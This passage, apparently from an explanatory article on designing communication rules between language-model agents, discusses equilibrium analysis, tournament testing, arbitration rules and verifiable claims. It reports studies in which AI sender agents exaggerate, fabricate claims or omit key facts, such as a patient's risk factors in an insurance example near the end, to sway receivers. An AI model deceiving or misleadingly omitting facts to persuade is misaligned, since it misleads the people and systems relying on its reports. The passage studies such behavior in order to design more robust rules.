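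Equilibrium analysis is therefore more useful for stress-testing a channel's rules than for predicting how agents will behave. A designer can measure how the current agents behave, compute how fully adapted agents would behave, and favor rules that work tolerably with both.

### Alternatives

#### Testing with the agents that will use the channel

The most direct alternative is to run the intended agents under each rule and measure the results. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) did this in *Verification Required* because their game, which had free text and a sequence of optional checks, was too complex for equilibrium analysis. They ran tournaments in which five models played as senders and receivers in recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and results depended heavily on the opponent, so testing with only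 one partner could be misleading.

Receivers that were not retrained resisted persuasion better against all the senders when their prompt included a playbook summarizing successful play from the tournaments.

Tests should cover behavior as well as outcomes. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model bid exactly truthfully in an auction designed to reward truthful bids, while another from the same family almost never did. The auction could look equally efficient with either model, so a designer who checked only efficiency could miss that the incentives had failed on one of them. That failure might matter in a different market.

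#### Designing for several behavioral types

A designer who is unsure how the sender will behave can choose a rule that does reasonably well with several types of sender. The last of the five rules in the table has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.029. Under this rule, the receiver takes the sender's number literally but never goes above 0.8. Goltsman and colleagues prove that this is the best rule against a strategic sender if the receiver can commit to a rule in advance, an arrangement they call *arbitration*.

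The sender has no reason to exaggerate beyond the action it wants, as with any receiver that takes messages literally. In the house example, the buyer bids whatever the agent names, up to $480,000. The buyer therefore overpays by $20,000 on most houses but benefits from the agent's knowledge.

The buyer must keep to the rule even after hearing "$450,000" and working out that the right bid is $430,000. A person might not, but a designer can program a software receiver to do so. The direct channel is still better on average if play has less than about a 48% chance of reaching its best equilibrium, assuming the sender otherwise names the state plus 0.2.

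The rule does not protect against a hostile sender. If a sender always said "0.8", the receiver's loss would be 0.173, about twice its loss from ignoring every message.

Rules of this kind require less reasoning from the players, because the sender can choose its best message without guessing how the receiver will interpret it. Some evidence from markets suggests that this helps. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that language-model agents come closer to the designer's intended result under *strategy-proof* rules, where honesty is the best choice whatever the others do.

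#### Making claims verifiable

A designer can also let the receiver check some claims instead of relying on cheap talk. If agents can easily prove what a survey found, those with good surveys will show them. Buyers then think worse of agents who show nothing, which gives those with the next-best surveys a reason to disclose too. In theory, this continues until nearly everyone discloses. The process can stop early if checking is difficult or proof is sometimes unavailable, because silence then doesn't necessarily mean a bad survey.

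Mahmud and colleagues studied that intermediate case. Their senders could mix checkable and uncheckable claims, and receivers had a limited budget for checks. Senders incurred a penalty if a reliable check contradicted them. As the rules made false claims riskier, senders fabricated less but left out more.

In one insurance example, the sender reported a genuine lab test, described the symptoms in strong terms and omitted the patient's risk factors. The receiver verified part of the claim and noticed the gap, but still assessed the claim too favorably. Checks can catch a false statement, but the receiver still has to judge what an omission means.
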